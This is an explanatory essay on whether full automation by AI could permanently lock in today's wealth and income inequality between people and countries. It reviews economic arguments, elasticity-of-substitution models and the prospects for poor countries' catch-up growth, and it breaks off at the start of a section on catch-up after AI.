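# Whether transformative AI could permanently lock in today's global inequalities

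## What it means to lock in inequality

Some economists and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence could make today's inequality permanent. Most people own little and live by selling their work. If machines could do nearly all of that work, the argument goes, income would come from owning the machines, and a person or country that entered such an economy with nothing would have no obvious way to acquire anything. Whoever was rich at the changeover would stay rich, perhaps for as long as there are people, so anyone who wanted to put right an old injustice would have to do it before the changeover.

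Writers on the subject use several terms for the technology, which mean different things. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever tasks it can or can't do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The argument about inequality mostly depends on something stronger, full automation, in which machines can do nearly all paid work, including physical work, so that human labour no longer limits production. If an AGI can draft contracts but can't mend a roof, roofers can still earn a wage, possibly a very good one. They can also still earn a wage if a robot can mend roofs but costs twice as much as a roofer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023), a paper on how long AI-run institutions could last, therefore uses a stricter definition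 of AGI, as AI that does every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. The transition is the period in which an economy moves from today's level of automation to full automation.

Capital is everything productive that someone can own, other than human labour, such as factories, robots, data centres and software. The capital share is the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on inequality after full automation, puts its historical range in developed countries at 20 to 40%. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the global capital share rose from 39% in 1980 to 47% in 2025, and that it is lower in Europe and North America than elsewhere. A little over half of the world's income therefore still goes to people for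 their work, and the worry is what happens when they lose that income.

### Income, wealth and power

Income is what someone receives over a year, and wealth is what they own minus what they owe. The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of inequality in either, and runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Our World in Data's *Income inequality* (2026) tracks it for incomes back to 1820. Wealth is more unequal than income in every time and place on record. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

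Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the richest tenth of the world's adults received 53% of all income, the top 1% received 20%, and the poorest half received 8%. These figures measure income after pensions and unemployment benefits but before other taxes and transfers. The richest tenth own 75% of personal wealth, the top 1% own 37%, and the poorest half own 2%, an average of about €6,500 each.

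If ownership became the only source of income and nothing else changed, the poorest half's share of the world's income would fall from 8% to about 2%. This estimate is rough because the people with the lowest incomes are not exactly the people with the least wealth, and some assets would earn more than others in an automated economy. Still, it shows that "today's inequality" is ambiguous. Full automation could preserve today's inequality of wealth, but income inequality would first have to rise to match it. Personal wealth also excludes net government wealth, which is 240% of a year's national income in East Asia and −14% in North America and Oceania. A state that owned the robots could pay its citizens from the proceeds, and their private wealth would then be a poor measure of their living standards.

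All these figures mix inequality between countries with inequality within them. The average person in North America and Oceania has about thirteen times the income of the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa, even after adjusting for prices. At the extremes, Gómez-Carrera and colleagues put average monthly income at about €12,110 in Luxembourg and barely €50 in Burundi. Within countries, they find that the average income of the top tenth ranges from about 9 times that of the bottom half in the most equal countries to 103 times in the least equal.

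Differences between countries account for a shrinking share of global inequality, mainly because China and then India grew so fast. In *The present and future of global inequality*, Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) attribute about 70% of global inequality in 2000 to differences in average living standards between countries. They project that inequality within countries will make up more than half of the total by the mid-2030s, though in one chart title they describe it as past half already. They also find that global inequality has fallen steeply. In 2000 the top tenth of the world's people consumed about 40 times as much on average as the bottom half, and in 2025 about 18 times as much. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues' income figures show much less change, with the poorest half's share of world income rising from 7% in 2000 to 8% now. The first team measures consumption and the second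 measures income, and each makes its own judgments about prices and missing data.

If Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues are even partly right, lock-in would not only preserve today's global inequality but also stop it from narrowing further. Average consumption in India rose from a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 to an eighth today. If it stayed at an eighth, Indian families would miss out on any further catching up.

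Power is the ability to shape the rules others live under. It has no standard measure of inequality like the Gini coefficient, and the evidence on how unequally people share it is patchy. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of the same 2026 report gives one example for people and one for countries. The richest tenth of citizens provide most of the political donations in France and South Korea. Countries that issue the world's reserve currencies can borrow cheaply and invest at higher returns, which moves about 1% of world GDP a year from poorer countries to richer ones, roughly three times what flows back as development aid. Neither example covers armies or control over the most capable AI systems. Power still needs to be considered separately, because income and power don't always go together. Someone living on a generous allowance from a handful of machine owners would have a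 good income and no wealth, and her power would depend on whether she could vote to raise the allowance.

### Lock-in is more than persistence

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to last for an extremely long time and ordinary means, such as elections, taxes, investment and migration, can no longer change it.

Writers disagree about how to define lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes it as the point when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to alter. Finnveden and colleagues object that how hard something is to alter depends on whose options one counts, so they define lock-in by uncertainty instead. Before some moment, nobody could confidently predict how a feature of the world would turn out in the long run, and after it only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*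 (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition available but finds it awkward, because there is no clear threshold for how much uncertainty has to disappear. He interprets lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that early events shape later ones in a way one could have foreseen.

The choice of definition matters when applied to wealth. Suppose a few families own almost everything, and a parliament could tax them but predictably never will. It is at least doubtful that this is lock-in on Ord's definition, since someone could change it. It is lock-in on Finnveden and colleagues' definition, and MacAskill regards cases where the people in charge could change society but won't as among the central ones. On the two-part definition, the answer depends on why the parliament never acts. If voters don't mind the arrangement, they may later come to object to it, but if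 the families control the army, ordinary means of changing it have stopped working.

Persistence is a much weaker condition than lock-in, and it is common in history. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish colonial rulers in Peru and Bolivia ran the *mita*, a system that forced people from certain districts to work in the mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) uses a regression discontinuity to compare places just inside and just outside the boundary of those districts. Some two hundred years after the *mita* ended, household consumption is still about 25% lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

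Despite this record, neither the *mita* nor its effects are locked in. The *mita* ended, and a district that grew three percentage points a year faster than its neighbours would close a 25% gap in about ten years, which nobody has the power to forbid. Much larger gaps can close too. In the middle of the twentieth century, East Asia was the world's poorest region, with an average yearly income below €1,000 in today's money. By Gómez-Carrera and colleagues' figures, it then grew by 4.2% a year for 75 years and now stands above €17,000. An observer in 1950 with two centuries of data might well have wrongly concluded that East Asia's poverty was permanent. A long record of poverty or inequality is therefore not enough to establish lock-in, and one has to name a mechanism that would keep working even when people tried to undo it.

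### Three outcomes that get run together

People who say that AI will "lock in inequality" may have any of three futures in mind.

In one sense of lock-in, each family's share of total wealth stays fixed. If one family is ten times as rich as another and both fortunes grow at 5% a year, the first stays ten times as rich. The gap in money still grows, though. If the families start with €1 million and €100,000, the gap widens from €900,000 to more than €10 million in fifty years.

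Lock-in can also mean that the ratio between the richer family's wealth and the poorer family's keeps growing. If the richer family earns 6% a year and the poorer one 5%, the ratio doubles about every 73 years, without limit. This can happen if the rich just persistently save a bit more or get slightly better returns.

The remaining possibility is that the transition creates a new inequality that then lasts, even if very little of the present ranking survives. The transition could make new fortunes and ruin old ones, for example by enriching whoever owns the leading AI companies or whichever country hosts the most robot factories. MacAskill's example of an outcome that could go either way is whether the United States or China emerges as the dominant power.

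Only fixed shares strictly preserve present inequality. In their essay, Trammell and Patel expect something close to this between countries, with relative incomes staying roughly proportional to the capital per person each country starts with. Between people, they expect the wealthiest and most patient savers to pull ever further ahead. Both forecasts start from the day of the transition, so today's distribution could change a good deal before then.

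The right remedy depends on how the transition would affect the distribution of wealth. If shares stay fixed, a single large transfer of assets beforehand would create a fairer distribution that lasts as long as the unfair one would have. If gaps widen, the effect of that transfer would erode, and only repeated redistribution would keep them from growing. If the transition reshuffles wealth, today's assets may be the wrong ones to transfer.

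Inequality can stay at a similar level while the people and countries at the top and bottom change. The richest tenth received 50% of world income in 1820, 60% in 1910 and 53% in 2025, so its share has changed little in two centuries. Over the same period, East Asia rose, as described above, and Europe, whose net holdings abroad had reached 71% of its GDP by 1914, lost most of them to wars, revolutions and decolonisation. A Gini coefficient doesn't capture such changes because it is the same whoever the rich are. Extreme inequality has thus lasted a long time without anything fixing particular people or countries in place, and the lock-in argument is that AI would do this.

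### The argument in six premises

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines the work of economists, who write mostly about wealth, with that of philosophers and others who write mostly about values and institutions. Few of these writers hold all six premises.

1. Full automation makes income depend on ownership. Wages dwindle as a source of income, and people live on what they own or on what an owner or a state gives them.
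2. Labour-rich countries lose their route to catching up. Poor countries have grown quickly by bringing in equipment and methods that already exist elsewhere and putting underused workers to work with them (economists call this catch-up growth). When labour adds little, that advantage is gone.
3. The forces that used to undo fortunes and empires stop working. Among these are spendthrift heirs, wars, revolutions, the deaths of rulers and inventions that made newcomers rich.
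4. Owners keep their property, and nobody makes them share it. Neither confiscation nor taxation spreads the returns widely enough to matter.
5. The result would be bad or unjust. This needs an argument of its own, because the poorest people in such a world might be far richer than they are now.
6. Action before the transition achieves more than action after it. Otherwise the sensible course might be to wait until there is much more to give away.

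The premises about ownership-based income, the end of the old levelling forces and the absence of sharing together imply lasting inequality between people, and the premise about catching up extends this to countries. Concluding that anyone should act, and urgently, also requires the moral premise and the one about timing. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 26% chance. The premises surely aren't independent, since owners strong enough to block a tax are probably strong enough to put down a revolution, so that person's figure should be higher. Still, an argument that depends on six premises deserves some suspicion even when each one looks sound.

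Trammell and Patel argue for the first two premises and for parts of the next two. But they think redistribution would remain feasible as long as democracy lasts, and they propose a progressive global tax on capital, so they treat the fourth premise as a danger to avert rather than a forecast. Finnveden and colleagues support the third premise only as a claim about what is feasible. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years, but they mostly leave aside whether anybody would build them. MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely this century, but he cares far more about which values persist than about whether any particular person or regime does.

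## How full automation could make ownership decide income

The premise that full automation would make income depend on ownership revives an older claim about inequality. The French economist Thomas Piketty made that claim famous in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), and most economists rejected it. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past, but they think AI would remove the reason the critics were right.

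### Piketty's thesis and its critics

According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty held that wealth concentrates across generations unless strong redistribution or a shock, such as a war or a spendthrift heir, interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income than poor people do and earn higher returns on their savings. Piketty's evidence on returns includes American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. He argued that the largest endowments earned the highest returns because they could hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments.

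Piketty (2016) states the thesis more mildly in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*. He assumes that families will always face shocks: some split an inheritance among many children, some investments fail, and some heirs spend everything. Families therefore keep moving up and down, and inequality settles at a finite level that depends on the gap between *r*, the rate of return on capital, and *g*, the growth rate of the economy. With a return of 5% and growth of 1%, a family can keep pace with the economy by reinvesting a fifth of its capital income, and can spend the rest. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the top 1%'s share of wealth from about 20–30% to 50–60%, roughly the difference between Europe today and Europe before the First World War.

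Concentrated wealth makes incomes very unequal only if capital earns a large part of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income because carrots account for such a small part of total income. Income inequality therefore depends heavily on whether capital's share of income rises or falls as owners accumulate capital.

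The standard answer is that capital's share of income doesn't rise as capital accumulates, because capital and labour complement each other. Once every carpenter in a workshop has a hammer or two, another hammer adds almost nothing, while another carpenter adds a lot. Accumulating capital therefore lowers the return on each unit of it and raises wages. If the return falls faster than the stock grows, owners as a group end up with less income than they started with. On this view, the rich can't keep increasing their share of income by saving.

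Several facts favour the critics. The capital share in rich countries moved within a fairly narrow range for centuries while the capital stock grew enormously. If machines could already produce without workers, saving alone would have kept economies growing and each new invention would have permanently raised the growth rate, yet the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate. Evidence also suggests that the recent rise in the capital share has little to do with machines. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studied seven large rich economies from 1948 to 2010 and found that the long-run increase, after subtracting depreciation, came entirely from housing. Housing's part of the capital share rose from roughly 3% of income to 9%, while the rest fell from 23% to 20%. He attributes housing's rise largely to scarce land and expensive building.

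In 2014, the Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists whether the gap between the after-tax return on capital and the growth rate was the most powerful force behind rising wealth inequality in the United States since the 1970s. According to Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"*, 59% disagreed and 21% strongly disagreed. Piketty would probably have disagreed too, since he attributes most of the rise in top American incomes to pay. The poll covered one country over forty years, not what would happen if machines could replace workers.

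### What the elasticity of substitution does

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists often work with a production function that keeps this number constant, as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, do for AI capital:

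$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *a* is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity. If each unit of capital and labour earns what it adds to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Suppose capital starts with one third of income and labour with two thirds, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. Capital per worker then rises 100-fold with no change in technology. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of 100 to 0.005 and capital's share drops to about 0.5%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio rises by a factor of 10 (the square root of 100) to 5 and capital's share reaches about 83%. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the shares do not change.

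The same function gives output, wages and returns, shown here as multiples of their starting values:

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.0002 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 0.05 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 0.4 |

Wages rise in every row, even the last, where labour's share of income falls from 67% to 17%. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour passes 1, but it lowers wages only once the elasticity passes about 3.

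For lock-in, though, the wage matters less than how many assets it can buy. If capital starts out returning 12% a year before depreciation, the average capital per worker is initially worth about four years' wages. In the last row of the table, capital has grown 100-fold and the wage fourfold, so the average holding is worth about 104 years' wages. A worker in that economy earns four times what she used to but has almost no chance of saving enough to match the average holding.

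Depreciation makes it harder for capital's share of income to rise. If machines earn 10% a year and lose 5% to wear, their owners keep 5%. If adding more machines lowers the 10% to 8%, owners keep 3%, so a 20% fall in the return before depreciation is a 40% fall after it. Rognlie estimates that the elasticity after depreciation is about 0.74 times the elasticity before it. On that estimate, the elasticity before depreciation has to exceed about 1.35, rather than 1, for capital's share of income after depreciation to rise. The adjustment is larger for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, such as AI chips.

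Piketty relied less on a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour than his critics suggest. He grants that in the simplest model, only an elasticity somewhat above 1 would explain why capital stocks and capital shares have risen together. But he prefers to explain the rise by property prices, energy and workers' weaker bargaining power, and says only that robots may matter in future.

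### Why full automation might raise it

Trammell and Patel argue that once robots can build, run and repair other robots without human help, owners can keep adding capital without running short of workers to use it. The return on each machine then falls slowly or not at all, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), also finds that growth speeds up dramatically and the labour share falls in any economy whose machines can produce more machines unaided.

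People could still have jobs in such an economy, perhaps at very high wages. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say they mean a world where capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labor.

A single elasticity describes this change only crudely, because better technology also moves tasks from people to machines. If production requires 100 tasks and machines do 60, adding more machines of the same kind makes the 40 human tasks a bottleneck and raises wages. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards the tasks where productivity has grown least. But higher wages also give firms a reason to keep automating the remaining tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the capital share tends to 100% even when tasks are complements, because the range of automated tasks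 widens fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect.

An elasticity below 1 therefore gives workers little protection. It describes what happens when more capital does the same tasks as before, but AI developers are trying to change which tasks capital can do.

The economists Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which the production of both goods and ideas becomes steadily more automated, and calibrated it to history. In the model, growth accelerates remarkably slowly because output depends on "weak links", the tasks that slowly improving humans still do after machines have taken over most of the others. If they are right, the transition could be long, and workers could earn good wages through much of it, which would give them time to buy assets. Ownership could still decide income once machines do the remaining tasks too.

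### How unequal incomes could become

Trammell and Patel write that if all Americans held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the Gini coefficient for wealth, as capital's share of income approached 100%.

People own different mixes of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips or robots. Company shares are more likely to gain value, but 42% of Americans own none. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. These figures alone imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 for share ownership, and the true coefficient is higher because holdings within the top 1% are also very unequal.

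Shares in private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy, are more concentrated still. Private firms accounted for 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing importance of software, designs and other intangible assets, which outsiders find hard to value. Trammell later played down the trend in a June 2026 discussion with Patel. He said that private firms still account for well under a fifth of the market value of all but the smallest companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and that he expected it to become easier for ordinary people to own a slice of the whole economy.

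After the transition, inequality would stay at whatever level it had reached if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income, and earned the same return, because every fortune would then grow by the same percentage each year. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

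Trammell and Patel doubt that people will save equally or earn equal returns. When all income comes from capital, a person's wealth grows each year by the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of income saved. Suppose two sisters inherit €1 million each, and one saves 80% of her income and the other 60%. At a 5% return, their fortunes grow by 4% and 3% a year, and after thirty years the thriftier sister has about a third more. But they expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%. At a 50% return, the fortunes grow by 40% and 30% a year, and after thirty years the thriftier sister has nine times as much. Limits on land and energy make it doubtful that such growth could last a century, but if it did, her heirs would have about 1,650 times as much as her sister's heirs.

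A gap in returns compounds in the same way. If both sisters reinvest everything, and one earns 52% while the other earns 50%, after thirty years the first has about one and a half times as much as the second. Large investors have such an advantage today because researching a private company costs about the same whether the investor puts in a thousand euros or a billion. AI could shrink this advantage by making good financial advice cheap, though Trammell and Patel think it is unlikely to disappear.

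How people invest also matters, even if they all have the same opportunities. Someone offered repeated even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning maximises her expected wealth by staking everything each time, but she then has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, she would stake a fifth of her wealth each time. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time. Few of today's rich follow the rule, so it would move wealth among owners, but it would not help people who start with nothing to invest.

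Historically, new fortunes have counteracted the concentration of wealth, because founders and early employees become rich at the expense of older money. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once machines that somebody owns do the work of entrepreneurs. The other ways a rich family can lose its wealth, such as spending its inheritance, would then matter much more.

### Evidence from today's economy

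Most research puts the elasticity well below 1 today. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a review cited by Trammell and Patel, pools 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example above, where capital per worker rises 100-fold, that range would leave owners with between 0.2% and 20% of income, down from a third. The true elasticity may be even lower. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias (journals' preference for some results over others) and two questionable choices of method lowers the average to 0.3.

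Such a large gap between two careful reviews is a reason not to rely on any one estimate. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises the deeper doubt that the elasticity may not be a stable quantity at all. "Capital" combines houses, lorries and data centres, which can only be added up by their prices, and those prices depend on the returns that the model is supposed to explain.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper in which Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI as a kind of capital separate from buildings and other equipment. They measure it by the chips used to train and run AI models, adjusted for quality. The American stock grew from 15 billion dollars in 2018 to 625 billion in 2024, while the quality-adjusted price of the chips fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. They estimate an elasticity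 of substitution of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment, which makes them complements. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%.

So AI hadn't broken the old pattern by 2024. But an elasticity of 0.89 isn't far from the threshold, and AI's estimated weight in production was only about 2.4%. The estimate is also for a bundle that includes machines, so it doesn't directly measure how easily AI replaces a worker. It mostly reflects a time when firms used AI as a tool for skilled staff. Nobody has yet observed machines that do everything workers do, so neither this estimate nor the older ones can rule out a high elasticity between such machines and workers.

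### Albrecht's objection

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) grants that AI may make it easy to substitute capital for labour and raise capital's share of income, but he argues that this share need not reach 100%. He says that would happen only if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, so that people had no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour.

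An elasticity above 1 isn't enough for capital to grow without limit, because people only add to their capital while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5% a year. Suppose, in the example with an elasticity of 2, that capital initially returns 12% and people stop adding to it when the return falls to 8%, with 5% for depreciation and 3% for waiting. Accumulation then stops once capital per worker has quadrupled, with the capital share at 50%. The 100-fold increase in the table would push the return down to 4.8%, so saving alone would never bring it about.

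Albrecht adds that fast progress raises the return investors need, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out. He thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, in which case investors would need a return of about 33% indefinitely. He calls the outcome in which labour earns nothing a knife-edge, and thinks a capital share that levels off at 60, 70 or 80% is a real possibility that Trammell and Patel skip.

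His point about levelling off is right. If the global capital share rose from 47% to 70% and nothing else changed, the poorest half of the world's share of income would fall from 8% to about 5%, rather than to 2%. They would also still earn wages and could save from them, however slowly.

The obsolescence argument is weaker. A chip loses value mostly because next year's chip does more for the same money, so the same saving also buys more computing power, and the stock of it can keep growing. "Knife-edge" is also a poor description of a condition that any return above the bar would satisfy. Full automation might clear even a bar of 33%. A researcher on a Forethought podcast estimated, from tables of what each industry buys from the others, that a self-replicating economy could roughly double every year if labour were free. That economy is hypothetical, but the estimate suggests that Albrecht's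 objection applies most strongly to partial automation, where people or some other scarce input still limit what machines can produce.

Albrecht also argues against the proposed remedy, a tax on capital. If people require a fixed return after tax, the tax makes them save less until the return before tax rises enough to offset it. Workers then have less capital to work with, so their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad but not from consuming it. This objection is serious for the transition but weaker under full automation, when few people have wages to lose.

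### Would people keep paying for people?

Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers, but by 1821 had decided that it often hurt them. In modern terms, Ricardo had come to believe that technical change was capital-biased, meaning that it raised the demand for capital and lowered the demand for labour. Wages can then fall while the economy grows. Economists still debate whether he was right about his own time. Krugman has moved in the other direction, and in June 2026 he was more sceptical of the extreme scenarios for AI than he had been a few months earlier.

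Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that machines did take over the jobs Ricardo worried about, yet the share of working-age Americans with a job is close to its highest ever. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services that needed workers. Imas thinks this could happen again in what he calls the relational sector, where part of what customers want is for a human to do the work. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI and still get paid for sitting down with the patient to explain the diagnosis.

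He has some experimental evidence. He and his colleagues asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that an AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human-made print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but the number of copies did not affect their offers for the AI-made one. People seem to pay for a connection with the artist that mass production weakens.

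The experiment shows that people will pay extra for human work. For wages to stay important, they would also have to spend a large share of their income on it, even as they became much richer. In the discussion with Patel, Trammell doubts that they would. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny part of the total. But he thinks it could go either way, as the example of computing shows. The number of transistors has multiplied trillions of times, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has declined because the value of each transistor fell faster than their number grew.

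Imas's case is also weaker if owners invest much of their income. Suppose everyone spends half of their consumption on human-made services and half on goods that machines make unaided. If nobody saves, wages are half of all income. But if workers spend everything they earn while owners reinvest 80% of their income in machines, wages are only a sixth. The owners who always want more wealth save the most, so over time they own more and more of the economy. Imas replied to Patel and Trammell that most rich people eventually want things other than more wealth, such as admiration. He had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions might be enough to concentrate ownership in this way.

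The human-services objection is therefore a strong argument against the idea that nobody will have a job, but a weaker one against the idea that ownership will decide who is rich. Whether it holds could still depend on data that nobody has collected. Imas complains that economists don't know what share of income people would spend on human work if machines offered a cheap alternative.

### How one could tell

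If capital were becoming self-replicating, the change should appear first in particular supply chains. A factory without workers is weak evidence of this, because people may still have mined the metal, built the machines and written the software. In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore tracks the "network-adjusted private capital share", the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. For computers and electronics made in the United States, this share has been stable at around 50%, Trammell told Patel. A steady rise towards 100% in chips, robots, power plants and mines together would mean that machines were increasingly able to make more machines without people. The Lab also watches for faster growth in output and productivity, and for higher interest rates.

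Bontadini and colleagues propose two other measures, the share of income that goes to AI capital and the cost of renting it. If AI gets cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is probably above 1 if AI's share of income rises and below 1 if it falls. Both measures are currently hard to estimate. A firm that uses AI through a cloud subscription records it as an ordinary expense, not as capital, and a few leading AI companies make up so much of the investment that the totals may not be representative of other firms.

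Labour's share of national income gets the most attention but is a poorer guide. Haver Analytics reports that the American share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and that AI has not yet caused a further fall. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) in September that he saw no limit to how far it could fall. But even the past decline depends on how income is classified. The Tax Foundation points out that counting everything except pay as capital income includes sales taxes and tariffs, which no owner receives. Labour's share could also hide the effects of automation. If people quickly had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent the rest of their income on one another's services, the share could hold steady, or even rise, after machines became able to reproduce without human help.

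## Whether poor countries could still catch up

Poor countries have an advantage in growth because they can catch up by importing better machines and methods, while a rich country that already uses the best ones grows only as fast as it can improve them. Trammell and Patel point out that over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest.

Part of this advantage arises because capital and labour complement each other. Suppose two countries use equally good methods, but one has an eighth as much capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1, workers in the poorer country produce half as much as those in the richer one, but each unit of capital there earns four times as much. If both countries invest the same fraction of their income, the poorer country's capital grows four times as fast before depreciation,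 and the gap narrows.

In practice, poor countries also use worse methods, and East Asia closed both gaps by exporting. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes manufacturing for export as the one development model that has been enormously successful over the past fifty years. Labour-intensive factories making cheap goods brought in jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and know-how, and countries then moved on to more complex products. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. South Korea saw that nobody had got rich that way and built up industry instead.

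### What changes when machines replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI could close this route to catching up. Poor countries sell their labour to the rest of the world, mostly in the form of goods such as clothes. If machines can make clothes cheaply, the price of these countries' exports falls relative to the price of their imports, and a whole country can end up poorer even though the world is richer.

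They show this with a simple model of world output *Y*, where *K* is capital (including skills), *L* is unskilled labour and α is the fraction of tasks that capital does:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad w = (1-\alpha)\frac{Y}{L}$$

The wage *w* is also the price of what the poor country sells. Automation raises α, which increases output but reduces labour's share of it. Suppose the world has 2 units of capital per worker, with units chosen so that automating more tasks raises output when there is more than 1. If α rises from a third to a half, output per worker rises by 12% and the wage falls by 16%. A country with nothing to sell but labour therefore loses 16% of its income. A government can tax the winners from automation to compensate the losers within its own country, but no government can do this for the whole world.

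This result holds in the short run. Automation also raises the return on capital, so people build more of it, and wages recover. If capital and labour are the only inputs, workers normally end up better off than before. But they can lose permanently if production also needs a scarce input, such as land or minerals, whose owners take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore conclude only that AI might stop poor countries from catching up, or perhaps even reverse their progress. They also think some countries, such as China, have already changed enough to be among the winners.

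Trammell and Patel draw a stronger conclusion from the same argument because they assume full automation. In the example of the two countries, machines would then need no workers, so a machine in the poorer country would earn no more than one in the richer country, and the poorer country's capital would no longer grow faster. Because the poorer country has an eighth of the capital per person, its income per person would go from half of the richer country's to an eighth and stay there. This is why Trammell and Patel expect relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to initial capital.

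The approximation assumes that countries invest the same fraction of their income. If each machine produces output worth half its cost every year, and the poorer country invests 30% of its output while the richer one invests 20%, the poorer country grows 5 percentage points a year faster and closes an eightfold gap in about 42 years. Investing that much would be hard for a poor population, and wealthier people have usually saved more. Still, a poorer country could catch up this way without depending on anyone's labour.

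A poor country might also attract foreign-owned automated factories. Trammell and Patel note that once factories don't need workers, their owners can build them anywhere, even in places with few people or little schooling. The host country would get tax revenue and rent for land and resources, but the factories would pay no wages. The profits would go to the owners abroad, who could build the next factory elsewhere if taxes were too high.

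Some countries could live off natural resources instead. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all these resources, their share of world income would probably take a long time to exceed 5%. They don't own all of them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

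Trammell and Patel expect this 5% share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though possibly not for a long time. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise find that when capital can fully replace labour, the long-run gains go to whatever remains scarce. But they warn that AI could help producers use less oil and other raw materials, which would hurt the countries that export them. Resources could make a few poor countries rich, but the others would need another way to catch up.

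### A fixed lag and a growing gap

Trammell and Patel describe where countries would end up after full automation. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines how far they would diverge before then. Its author, Latham-Proença, sets out the mathematics in *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026).

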